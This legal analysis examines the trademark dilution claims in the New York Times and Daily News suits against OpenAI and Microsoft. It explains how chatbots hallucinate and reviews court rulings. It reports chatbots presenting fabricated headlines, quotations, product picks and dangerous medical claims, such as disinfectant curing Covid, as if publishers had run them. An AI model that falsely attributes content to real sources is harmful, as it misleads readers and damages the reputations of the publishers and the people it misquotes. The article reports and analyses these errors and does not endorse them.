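# New York Times v. OpenAI: the claims over false attribution, hallucination and trademark dilution

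## The lawsuit, chatbot hallucination and trademark dilution law

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 27 December 2023 in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. The case, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, also names seven companies affiliated with OpenAI as defendants. Most of the case concerns copyright, with the Times accusing both firms of copying millions of its articles to build their products. In a smaller part of the case, the Times claims that the chatbots damage its trademarks by crediting it with articles, quotations and product recommendations that it never published.

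Two law firms, Susman Godfrey and Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck, drafted The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), which opened the case. It has 69 pages and seven counts. The first four counts allege forms of copyright infringement, the fifth the removal of copyright notices and similar information, and the sixth unfair competition. The seventh alleges trademark dilution, in seven short paragraphs. The Times seeks its "billions of dollars" for the copying.

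The products at issue all run on OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI, added a chatbot called Bing Chat to its search engine. It later renamed the chatbot Copilot. In May 2023 the two companies added "Browse with Bing", which let ChatGPT search the web.

Other publishers soon brought similar suits before the same judge, Sidney H. Stein, who describes them in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* of April 2025. Eight newspapers sued on 30 April 2024, among them the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post. They made the same kinds of claim as the Times and added one under New York's dilution statute. Only four of them (the three just named and the Mercury News of San Jose) bring the federal dilution claim. The Center for Investigative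 Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, sued in June 2024 without a trademark claim.

### How a chatbot invents an article

A large language model, the program inside a chatbot, computes which words are likely to come next in a stretch of text. It does this using a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts existing text well. To write, the software adds a likely word, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats, without checking whether the sentences it produces are true.

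Much of language follows patterns, including newspaper headlines and the web addresses of articles, which often combine a date, a section name and a few hyphenated words. A model that has learned those patterns can produce a new headline and address that look exactly right, but the patterns don't show whether the newspaper ever ran the article. People in the field call the resulting error a hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or has no basis in any source. False attribution, the kind at issue in the lawsuit, credits a named publisher with content it did not publish.

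Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of why training produces such errors even when every training text is accurate. They begin with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used for this by counting a statement as valid if the model rates it above a certain probability. A model that sorts badly will therefore also produce false statements, at a rate at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. This bound is weaker if wrong answers do not greatly outnumber right ones, or if the model's probabilities do not match real frequencies. Sorting is least accurate for arbitrary facts that the training text rarely mentions. OpenAI's plain-language companion, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares the task to guessing a pet's birthday from its photograph. If a fifth of the birthdays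 in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training.

Headlines are less arbitrary than birthdays, so that figure does not apply to them. But Kalai and colleagues also report a test much closer to the Times's complaint. They asked three chatbots, none of which used web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was believable but wrong.

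Developers then train the model further, partly to suppress errors of this sort. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores end up tuning it to guess.

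Anthropic, another AI developer, traced a mechanism inside its own model that declines to answer by default, and found that recognition of a familiar subject switches it off. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes how this can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, and answers anyway. A request for an obscure article from a very famous newspaper seems a natural candidate for this error. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten fairly small models. Just before each response began, they compared the model's score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of an "I don't know". The gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet it still favoured answering an average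 of 27% of the unanswerable ones. ChatGPT runs on much larger models, so I expect the pattern to carry over more readily than the percentage.

Models fabricate academic references by attaching real authors' names to titles that nobody published, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes, and formatting the result correctly. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of published papers that found thousands of suspected fabrications, some with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. In one surgical article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Because many details in these references are genuine, a reader is unlikely to spot a fake without looking it up.

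### What retrieval changes

Bing Chat and Browse with Bing look up information before they answer. According to The New York Times, the system receives a question, fetches relevant documents, combines them with the question, and passes both to the language model, which writes the answer. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It reduces hallucination because the model does not have to rely on what is stored in its parameters.

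Retrieval also allows a different error, in which the chatbot misreports a real article. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) points out that an answer can contradict the fetched text, or add to it, even when the right passage is in the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, gives several causes: the fetched passage may be on the right topic but lack the answer, two documents may disagree, or the model may make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt. The survey cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools built on retrieval. When a search returns nothing useful, the model still tends to guess.

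Even chatbots that can search the web invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 53,090 links from ten systems with web access, most of them models from 2024 and 2025. Because real pages often disappear, they looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and classed it as invented if the archive held no copy. By that measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the system. The archive is incomplete, so some real pages were probably misclassified. Still, none of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

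A reader who clicks on an invented link may discover that nothing is there. When a chatbot misreports a real article, however, the link to the publisher's own site works, and the reader has to open the article and compare it with the chatbot's account to find the error.

Both errors are the opposite of regurgitation, the subject of the copyright claims, in which a model harms the Times by repeating articles from its training data word for word or nearly so. The same request can lead to either result. When a user asked Bing Chat for the sixth paragraph of a Times article, it fabricated one, which became part of the trademark claim. In the Times's view, an accurate answer would have infringed its copyright. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore cannot satisfy the Times simply by making their chatbots quote it more accurately.

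### Trademark dilution

A seller commits ordinary trademark infringement by using a name that is likely to mislead buyers about whose goods they are getting. Dilution law protects the standing of a famous name, even when no buyer is confused. The Times pleads a form of dilution called tarnishment, which Lake and Park (2024), in *Hallucinations as Trademark Tarnishment*, illustrate with Barbie cigarettes. Smokers might understand that the doll's maker had nothing to do with the cigarettes, but the association could still hurt the brand. The other form is blurring, where a famous name becomes less distinctive because it appears on unrelated goods, such as Lake and Park's example of Barbie door handles.

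The federal rule is in subsection (c) of the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 1125*, part of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. A plaintiff has to establish four elements:

1. The mark is famous.
2. The defendant uses it in commerce.
3. That use began after the mark became famous.
4. The use is likely to dilute the mark by blurring or tarnishment.

The word "likely" in the fourth element is a fairly recent addition. When the owners of Victoria's Secret sued a shop called Victor's Little Secret, the Supreme Court held in 2003 that a plaintiff must prove actual dilution. Congress changed the law in 2006 to require only likely dilution, according to the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *15.32 Trademark Dilution (15 U.S.C. § 1125(c))*. A plaintiff today also does not have to show economic injury or competition with the defendant.

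The threshold for fame is high: the "general consuming public of the United States" must recognise the mark as a sign of where the goods or services come from, so a reputation within one trade is not enough. Courts may weigh all relevant factors, including four listed by Congress: how long and how widely the mark has been advertised and publicised, how much the owner sells under it and where, how many people actually recognise it, and whether it is on the federal register. The Times relies on registrations for "The New York Times", "nytimes" and "nytimes.com". Lake and Park include Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, among the marks in dispute, but the dilution count does not name it. That could matter because fame belongs to a particular mark, so the newspaper's fame does not automatically extend to Wirecutter.

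Congress defined tarnishment as an "association arising from the similarity" between a mark and a famous mark that "harms the reputation of the famous mark". It listed six factors for judging blurring but none for tarnishment, so courts have less guidance on tarnishment. The definition also fits a cigarette maker putting the Barbie name on its own product better than it fits a chatbot printing the name of the Times in a sentence about the Times. It is debatable whether the chatbot's output counts as use of a mark under the statute, and Congress separately exempted some uses, including certain fair uses and news reporting.

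The Times could have framed its grievance in other ways. Subsection (a) of the same section covers false designation of origin, meaning a use that is likely to mislead people about who made, sponsored or approved something. It does not require fame. The complaint states that users wrongly believe the Times vetted and published what they are reading, which sounds like a claim of this kind, but none of the seven counts makes it. Another route would be defamation, a state-law claim that requires a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, made to someone else, that injures the plaintiff's reputation. The plaintiff must also prove fault, and a public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Dilution requires neither fault nor falsehood. Selling Barbie cigarettes, for example, could dilute the Barbie trademark without any false statement.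 Falsehood matters to the Times's dilution claim because being associated with false statements would harm a newspaper that trades on accuracy.

This easier route offers a weaker remedy. The normal remedy for dilution is an injunction, a court order to stop, and the court can refuse one it considers unfair. A plaintiff can recover money only if the defendant first used the diluting mark in commerce after 6 October 2006, which is no obstacle here, and acted wilfully. For tarnishment, the defendant must have "willfully intended to harm the reputation of the famous mark". A plaintiff who proves this can seek the defendant's profits and damages for its own losses, and the court may order the offending material destroyed.

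The complaint looks thin on intent. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft know their products attribute inaccurate content to it and continue to profit from them, and concludes that the violation is intentional. But the statute requires an intent to damage the newspaper's reputation, and knowing that a product makes a certain kind of mistake falls short of that. The demand that the court order the GPT models destroyed does not help, because it rests on copyright law.

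An injunction also poses difficulties, since no one can reliably stop a language model from ever inventing an article. A licence, the usual commercial settlement, would be a poor fit too. Lake and Park observe that trademark owners have to control the quality of whatever goes out under their marks, and the Times could hardly promise that for text a chatbot writes anew for each request.

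## The publishers' case: invented articles, false quotations and Wirecutter picks

The publishers' case rests on the trust readers place in a newspaper's name. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes a newsroom with hundreds of editors, at least two of whom review each piece before publication. Readers cannot see that work, so they rely on the name. When a chatbot puts the same name on a paragraph it has made up, readers trust it just as much, though no editor has seen it, and they may blame the Times if it is wrong.

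The New York Times calls the result "misinformation" and alleges that even human reviewers find it very hard to tell from truthful output. The eight newspapers in the parallel suit use stronger language, alleging in Daily News' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that the chatbots produce hallucinations that "malign the Publishers' credibility". A newspaper can't correct a false article in somebody's private chat as it can its own errors, because it will probably never learn of the article. ChatGPT had about 173 million users by April 2023, so even a rare error could reach many people.

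### The false outputs in the Times's complaint

The Times's lawyers gave five examples in December 2023, all from systems that OpenAI and Microsoft have since replaced.

In the simplest example, someone asked ChatGPT, "Can you provide New York Times articles about the Covid-19 Pandemic?" through its API, the interface that software developers use. The model returned five headlines, each with an address on the Times's website. The New York Times says that it never published articles with those titles and that the addresses do not lead to live pages. The headlines are convincing, such as "The U.S. Faces a Dark Winter as Covid-19 Cases Soar". Only one result looks odd, because the address for "A Year of Pandemic Living in Photos" contains the date 11 March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun.

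In another request, a user asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which office chairs Wirecutter recommended. GPT-4 listed the site's top four picks, but it also falsely said that Wirecutter recommended two others, the Fully Balans Chair and a La-Z-Boy executive chair called the Trafford Big & Tall. The four correct picks make the two false ones harder to catch, since a reader who checks the first few will find them correct.

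In the third example, the user asked for an essay on how major newspapers had covered a link between orange juice and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer. A GPT model, whose version the lawyers do not specify, wrote that the Times had published "Study Finds Possible Link between Orange Juice and Non-Hodgkin's Lymphoma" on 10 January 2020. The Times never published such an article. But the user had already stated in the prompt that newspapers were reporting the link, so the model was supplying details for a mistaken premise.

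The Covid question had no false premise, but the headlines invented in response probably did the Times little harm, because they resemble stories it might well have run. An innocent question that led to a seriously damaging answer would be a better example. The answer about office chairs comes closer, although the harm there is questionable shopping advice.

In the other two examples, the user asked Bing Chat about a real Times article. One was "Inside Amazon – Wrestling Big Ideas in a Bruising Workplace". When asked for the article's sixth paragraph, Bing Chat invented one that quoted Moira Forbes, the daughter of the magazine publisher Steve Forbes. The Times says the quotations do not appear in the article or anywhere else on the internet. The error also affects Moira Forbes, who is not a party to the case, because readers would believe she had spoken to the newspaper.

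### The heart-healthy foods

The last example is the strongest, because the user gave Bing Chat a link to the source, a Times article called "A Heart-Healthy Way to Eat". The user asked for "the 15 most heart-healthy foods to eat" according to the newspaper. Bing Chat replied with a numbered list of 15 foods, introduced with "According to the article you provided". The list included whole grains, tomatoes and, at number 14, "red wine (in moderation)".

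The article had no list of heart-healthy foods, and 12 of the 15 foods on Bing Chat's list, including red wine, did not appear in it. Recommending wine also contradicts other Times reporting. In a footnote, the paper's lawyers cite an April 2023 article headlined "Moderate Drinking Has No Health Benefits, Analysis of Decades of Research Finds". A user who trusted Bing Chat would have believed that the Times recommended red wine for the heart.

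This request also wrongly assumed that the article listed 15 foods. Anyone who opened the article could have seen the mistake, and the user had supplied the link so that Bing Chat would consult it. The complaint does not establish whether the system obtained the text. If it did not, perhaps because of the Times's paywall, the model wrote a generic list and credited it to a page it had not received. If it did, the model added foods until it reached the number in the question. In both cases the introduction falsely attributed ordinary dietary advice to the Times, and the user, who had chosen the article, had little reason to doubt it.

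### Copying and invention as separate wrongs

The Times objects both to chatbots reproducing its articles and to chatbots inventing articles and attributing them to the paper. Its lawyers plead these as separate wrongs because they fall under different areas of law. Copyright protects the words an author wrote, so it doesn't cover the invented Amazon paragraph, which contains none of the Times's words. Trademark law protects a name as a sign of who stands behind a product. It offers little remedy when a chatbot credits a faithful excerpt to the Times, because readers are correctly told who wrote it.

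The two wrongs also harm Wirecutter in different ways. The site earns most of its revenue from commissions, which retailers pay when readers buy through its links. Browse with Bing correctly listed all four kitchen scales Wirecutter recommended and explained the choices, largely in Wirecutter's own words. Someone who has read that answer has little reason to visit the site, so Wirecutter may lose the commission. The invented chair picks put future business at risk, because a buyer who dislikes one of the chairs may stop trusting the site. GPT-4's answer about chairs involved both wrongs, since it listed four real picks and two false ones.

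The New York Times says a chatbot could acceptably respond with a plain link to the article instead of an "unauthorized copy" or an "inaccurate forgery". This position is consistent, and search engines have long done roughly what it describes. But it would let a chatbot do very little when asked about the news unless its developer first paid for a licence.

### Count VII

The trademark dilution count turns the examples into a legal claim by the following steps:

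1. The Times owns distinctive and famous trademarks.
2. OpenAI and Microsoft use those marks without permission in their products' outputs, as part of a business that they run for profit throughout the United States.
3. They place the marks on "lower quality and inaccurate writing", which tarnishes them.
4. They know that their products falsely attribute inaccurate content to the Times, yet continue to profit from it, so the violation is intentional.
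5. The Times suffers damage to its reputation for accuracy, originality and quality.
6. That damage has caused economic loss and will continue to do so.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The count incorporates everything earlier in the complaint, so the five examples support the allegations that the marks appeared in outputs and that the writing was inaccurate. But as evidence of damage, the Times identifies in the count no reader whom a chatbot deceived and no subscription that it lost. The lawyers also do not say who typed the prompts. If the Times's staff or lawyers did, the examples would show what the products could produce, but would not show that any member of the public saw those answers.

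The Times pleaded only tarnishment. That claim fits the lymphoma headline better than the invented Covid headlines, which sound respectable and so hardly make the newspaper look bad. The Covid headlines might still make the Times's name a less reliable sign of where an article came from, which is closer to blurring, the other form of dilution.

The dilution count does not list Wirecutter among the diluted marks, so a chair recommendation falsely attributed to Wirecutter helps the claim only if shoppers disappointed with Wirecutter also think less of "The New York Times". That presumably depends on their knowing that the same company owns both.

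The Times also alleged that hallucinations "mislead users as to the source of the information they are obtaining". That would have carried more weight in a claim for false designation of origin, which the Times never brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, than it does in a dilution claim.

The Times voluntarily dropped Count VII on 25 June 2026. It kept all five examples in its proposed amended complaint, but they no longer support a trademark claim.

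### The Daily News examples

The eight newspapers describe more dangerous outputs in their original complaint, Daily News (2024). They give four examples, one for each of the four newspapers that brought dilution claims:

| Newspaper | System | False attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Daily News | ChatGPT | It promoted the idea that injecting disinfectants could cure Covid-19 |
| Mercury News | A GPT model | It endorsed injecting disinfectant to cure Covid-19 |
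| Chicago Tribune | ChatGPT | It recommended the Boppy Original Newborn Lounger |
| Denver Post | A GPT model | It published research and medical observations that smoking can cure asthma |

A newspaper that had published any of the medical claims would deserve to lose readers, so these outputs fit the idea of tarnishment better than most of the Times's examples. But two of the prompts assumed that such coverage existed. One asked which New York newspapers had provided evidence for the disinfectant theory, and the other requested an essay about Denver newspapers' reporting that smoking cures asthma. The lawyers describe the Mercury News output without giving its prompt.

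The infant lounger is the most persuasive of the four. Someone asked which lounger the Chicago Tribune recommended, as a new parent might. ChatGPT named a product that the Tribune had never recommended and that had been linked to infant deaths and recalled in 2021. The question assumed that the newspaper had recommended a lounger, but it did not steer the model towards a dangerous one. A lawyer for the publishers raised a similar risk for Wirecutter at a hearing in January 2025, arguing that a false recommendation could do even more harm if the manufacturer later recalled the product, according to courtroom notes in *As OpenAI and Microsoft Are Sued by NYT Even Locations of Users* (Lee, 2026).

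The legal claim closely follows the Times's, with two additions. The Times asserted in one sentence that its marks were famous, while the Daily News complaint spends about ten paragraphs on circulation, advertising and prizes, including the Chicago Tribune's 28 Pulitzers. Some of the figures are old, such as the Mercury News's circulation ranking from 2013. The four newspapers also brought a second dilution count under New York law, alleging that their marks were distinctive and that the outputs injured their business reputation, but not repeating the allegation of nationwide fame.

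The Daily News plaintiffs asked to drop their dilution claims a day after the Times did (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Daily News plaintiffs follow New York Times strategy*, 2026). Like the Times, they kept the examples in their proposed complaint.

### How later suits widened the theory

Other publishers had made similar claims by then. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and gaming sites, alleged that OpenAI's models misattributed content to it, and pleaded dilution under federal and Delaware law, according to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025). Its claim was closer to the newspapers' than those in the suits against Perplexity were.

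Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which searches the web and writes a reply with citations. Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster sued it in 2025 over incorrect citations and attributions displayed alongside their brands. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the publishers' trademark claim concerns how the product presents its answers, including the logos and source panels that can make wrong information look endorsed. A logo beside an answer is much closer to ordinary trademark use than a newspaper's name in the middle of a sentence. It is also easier to hold a company responsible for a source panel its designers chose to display than for a sentence a model composed.

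The Times sued Perplexity on 5 December 2025, again alleging that a chatbot had attributed invented information to it, this time beside its registered trademarks. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* lists false designation of origin and trademark infringement among the claims, as well as dilution. The Times thus had a claim that fit its allegation that users were misled about the source, which it had first made against OpenAI and Microsoft two years earlier.

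Perplexity asked the court to narrow this suit and a similar one by the Chicago Tribune. According to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), the two newspapers replied in May 2026 that the company could not blame users for what its own system generated. That argument could also help publishers whose examples rely on leading prompts, such as the one about orange juice.

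Britannica and Merriam-Webster also sued OpenAI, on 13 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026). They combine false designation and dilution in one count and, unlike the Times in 2023, plead blurring as well as tarnishment. Reed Smith identifies two harms in their complaint: ChatGPT invents text and attributes it to the plaintiffs, and it purports to reproduce their content but omits or changes parts without telling the user. The Times made a similar allegation about incomplete copies in its suit against Perplexity.

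This second harm makes copying and invention harder to separate. Suppose a chatbot reproduces most of a Britannica entry but drops an important qualification without saying so. The copied sentences could infringe copyright, and the omission misrepresents what Britannica published, even though every remaining sentence is genuine. The theory could cover many answers, since chatbots constantly shorten their sources. It seems strongest when the chatbot presents its answer as the full text, because people who ask for a summary expect it to leave things out.

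Reed Smith also points out that the trademark claim does not require proof of copying, so a publisher could sue over text that a chatbot produces under the publisher's name even if OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

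## The defendants' answers and the court's rulings

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft asked Judge Stein to dismiss the Times's dilution count in the two and a half years it stood. The dilution arguments he has ruled on were narrow and came from motions in the parallel suits. OpenAI disputed that the publishers' marks were famous, and Microsoft disputed that New York's dilution statute was constitutional. Neither company argued in those motions that a false attribution cannot tarnish a mark.

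The broader objections come from the wording of the federal statute, older trademark cases and lawyers outside the lawsuit. They may well be better than the arguments OpenAI and Microsoft made, but they are not the defendants' stated position.

### The "hacking" accusation and the prompts

In February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. The accusation concerned Exhibit J, an attachment to the complaint that shows GPT-4 reproducing Times articles. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, each prompt in the exhibit quotes part of an article, and the model supplies a further excerpt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still pursuing the matter two years later, when it asked to see the prompts and question the consultant who had worked on the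 exhibit. This dispute is about regurgitation, and does not extend to the headlines about Covid-19 that ChatGPT invented without being tricked.

A milder objection applies to some of the hallucination examples. The orange juice prompt and two of the Daily News prompts assumed coverage that never existed, so a defendant could say that the user got the answer they asked for. This objection is weaker for the Wirecutter example, because an ordinary reader might well ask which office chairs Wirecutter recommends.

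Judge Stein rejected a similar argument in the Ziff Davis case. OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had made ChatGPT reproduce its articles without their copyright notices. Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) held that these outputs showed what ChatGPT could do, which made it plausible that other users had received similar ones. That ruling concerned a copyright claim at the start of a case, the only stage when plausibility is enough. At trial, a publisher alleging dilution would probably need evidence that real readers saw the false attributions.

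### Objections drawn from the statute

Congress excluded from dilution any fair use of a famous mark "other than as a designation of source for the person's own goods or services". The exclusion covers nominative fair use, which means using a mark to refer to its owner's products, and commentary on the owner or those products. A chatbot can hardly answer a question about the chairs Wirecutter recommends without using the name.

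This defence works for the four genuine picks in GPT-4's answer. It is weak for the two false picks and the invented Covid headlines, because there the names did not refer to any real recommendation or article. The red wine answer is the Times's best example of harm, but it is one of the easier ones to defend, because Bing Chat was describing a real Times article, even if inaccurately, and the exclusion does not expressly require commentary to be accurate.

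A related objection is that dilution law targets companies that put a famous name on their own goods, and OpenAI sells its chatbot under the name ChatGPT. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Stein, rejected a dilution claim on roughly this ground in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). eBay had used Tiffany's name to advertise jewellery that others sold on its site, some of it counterfeit. Since eBay had not used the name for its own products, the court found no second product that could tarnish Tiffany's mark.

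The objection based on eBay looks the most dangerous to the publishers. A publisher could reply that eBay's sellers supplied the counterfeits, whereas OpenAI's model writes the false article itself, so the invented paragraph quoting Moira Forbes is the chatbot's own product under the Times's name. The distinction is fair, but Judge Stein has not ruled on it.

Perplexity made a different argument in its answer to the Times, suggesting that merely citing a source does not lead consumers to think the two companies are affiliated, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. That is a sensible reply to a claim of infringement or false designation of origin, which depend on confusion, but a weaker reply to a dilution claim, which does not require it. Kramarsky, a commentator quoted in the same article, thought that attaching false facts to the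 newspaper's name made for "a pretty good claim".

It is also debatable whether tarnishment covers inaccuracy. In *Deere v. MTD Products* (1994), the Second Circuit described tarnishment as linking a mark to products of "shoddy quality" or showing it in an unwholesome setting. An invented news story is shoddy by a newspaper's standards, and the Times similarly objected in its complaint to "lower quality and inaccurate writing".

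The deeper difficulty with the dilution claim is how the harm comes about. Barbie cigarettes could hurt the doll's maker even if no one thought it had made them. But a reader who knows that ChatGPT made up a Times article will mostly think less of ChatGPT. The Times suffers when readers believe the attribution and are therefore confused about the source. Such confusion does not defeat a dilution claim, but it is the harm that the rule on false designation of origin addresses.

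ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court relied partly on such notices when it rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false summary of a lawsuit. But a shopper cannot learn from a general warning which two of six chairs Wirecutter never recommended. Warnings might matter more to the money at stake, because a company that tells its users to expect errors seems unlikely to have "willfully intended" to damage a newspaper's reputation.

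### The April 2025 opinion

Judge Stein decided the motions to dismiss in the Times, Daily News and Center for Investigative Reporting cases together on 4 April 2025. At that stage he had to assume that the publishers' factual allegations were true. OpenAI challenged the federal dilution claim that four of the Daily News plaintiffs had brought.

Judge Stein let the four newspapers' dilution claim proceed because he found their allegations of fame sufficient. Courts have dismissed dilution claims that supported fame only with a sentence declaring the mark "widely recognized", but the newspapers had alleged much more. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, they alleged that each paper had published for more than a century and that together they reached millions of readers and circulated in all 50 states. They also alleged that they had invested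 hundreds of millions of dollars in their operations, that national broadcasters had featured their stories, and that they had won numerous Pulitzer Prizes. The opinion lists eight Pulitzers for the Tribune, while the newspapers had claimed 28.

The newspapers still had to prove that their marks were famous. Circulation in every state does not establish recognition by the general public, and it is doubtful that most people in Florida or Maine could say what the Mercury News is. OpenAI could have raised the point again later, using consumer surveys.

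Microsoft challenged the New York claim in its *Memorandum in Support of Partial Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2024), filed that June. It relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. The rule stops a state from favouring its own businesses over those elsewhere and, less often, from burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. Microsoft argued that the newspapers were asking the court to regulate business outside New York.

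Judge Stein disagreed. The New York law applies to marks on goods sold or transported in the state, and Microsoft had not identified any out-of-state competitor that the law put at a disadvantage. He also relied on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down state laws merely because they have practical effects elsewhere.

Both dilution claims therefore survived, but the opinion does not hold that a hallucination can tarnish a trademark. Judge Stein described the hallucinations in his account of the facts and listed likely dilution among the four elements of the federal claim. OpenAI had contested only fame, so he had no reason to decide whether the newspapers had adequately alleged likely dilution. The Times's own dilution count was not before him.

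### Why credit to Wirecutter sank another claim

In the same opinion, the court dismissed a separate claim about Wirecutter. The Times had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of unfair competition by misappropriation, which roughly means profiting from work that someone else paid for. Federal copyright law displaces most state-law claims of this kind. A narrow exception for "hot news" requires at least information that is valuable because it is timely, a defendant who free-rides on the plaintiff's effort, and a threat to the existence of the plaintiff's product.

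At the hearing, the Times's lawyers argued that Wirecutter's recommendations are time-sensitive because some appear just before Black Friday or Christmas. Judge Stein was not persuaded. He noted that Wirecutter builds its catalogue through long testing and that the Times had complained of lost commissions, which can happen at any time of year.

He also found no free-riding, which in this area of law means selling someone else's reporting as your own, because the chatbots had credited Wirecutter by name. The paragraphs he cited for this include the office-chair answer, so he counted an output with two false recommendations as crediting the site. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the Times cannot bring it again.

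The defendants could point to the credit given to Wirecutter as a defence to misappropriation and still face a trademark dilution claim because of it. Dilution requires use of the name, and the Times complained that the name appeared on advice Wirecutter never gave. A chatbot that presented Wirecutter's picks as its own would not have used the name, so it could not have tarnished it.

One of the judge's remarks might have helped the Times with its dilution claim. He said the recommendations would have "little value" without the attribution to Wirecutter, since the users had asked for Wirecutter's advice. A trademark lawyer could argue from this that the name adds value to the answer, so the chatbot's developer benefits commercially from the mark. A defence lawyer would reply that the name had value only because it showed users whose advice they were reading, and that nominative fair use protects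 using a name for that purpose.

### The Ziff Davis ruling

Ziff Davis claimed that seven of its marks were famous: MASHABLE, LIFEHACKER, CNET, ZDNET, PCMAG, BABYCENTER and IGN. OpenAI answered that Ziff Davis had described famous publications, not famous marks, and that any fame was limited to particular audiences. On 15 December 2025, Judge Stein allowed the claim for MASHABLE and dismissed it for the other six.

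The claim over the MASHABLE mark survived because Ziff Davis alleged that the site had won its awards and readers "under the MASHABLE Mark". For the other six sites, Stein explained, the company had shown at most that the brands were well known. It had not alleged that they operated under widely recognised marks or said how much it had advertised each mark, and it gave revenue only for broad groups of sites. Popularity did not explain the difference, since Mashable averaged 12.9 million visitors a month and the other six ranged from 3.2 million to 23.9 million.

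This is a fine distinction, since CNET's readers presumably know the site by that name. Better drafting might have saved the claims over some of the other marks. OpenAI's second argument could have caused more lasting trouble, because a technology site can have an enormous readership and still be unknown to most of the public.

The Times left Wirecutter out of its dilution count, and a claim for that mark would have been weak under this reasoning. The Times describes the site's "brand" and the tens of thousands of hours that its staff spend on tests each year, but that work is evidence of quality rather than fame. To protect Wirecutter directly, the Times would have had to plead that mark's fame separately, with figures for its audience, advertising and sales, and then prove that people who never read product reviews know the name.

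Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reads the decision as confirming that a publisher can state a dilution claim over AI output that contains none of its content. That accurately describes the result for MASHABLE, but the decision is weaker as a precedent because OpenAI had again contested only whether the mark was famous. OpenAI did not ask the judge to dismiss Ziff Davis's separate claim under Delaware law.

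The judge put the claims about newer models on hold, including those about GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. A ruling in the case would therefore concern older systems, at least at first.

### Rulings in other courts

A group of publishers that includes Forbes and The Atlantic got further on false attribution in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. They sued the AI developer Cohere partly because its chatbot had presented invented articles under their names. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same federal court as Judge Stein, refused to dismiss their trademark claims. Those claims, for infringement and false designation of origin, depend on confusion. The decision therefore supports the idea that a false byline can mislead readers about an article's source, but it leaves open whether the byline also dilutes the mark.

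An English court has come closer to deciding the issue of reputation in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator that had produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermark. After a trial, the High Court found in November 2025 that some of them infringed Getty's trademarks, but it rejected the claim that relied on the marks' reputation. English law has its own test for such harm, and the ruling does not bind an American judge, but it shows how a publisher could win a claim based on confusion and still lose one based on reputation.

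The Times's suit against Perplexity could produce a more direct answer because it includes a dilution claim. Law360 lists the case before another judge, Loretta A. Preska.

### Where the claims stand in late 2026

The Times dropped its dilution count on 25 June 2026, while it was also giving up its contributory copyright infringement claim against OpenAI. It abandoned the infringement claim after OpenAI argued that the newspaper could not prove the required intent following the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). *Cox* is a copyright case, so it does not explain why the Times dropped the dilution count too. The Times may have wanted a simpler case, or may have doubted that it could prove fame, harm and intent for a claim worth little compared with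 its copyright demands.

The New York Times struck the dilution count from its proposed third amended complaint, and the Daily News plaintiffs dropped theirs a day later. The opening pages of Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) still accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of "actively tarnishing the newspapers' reputations."

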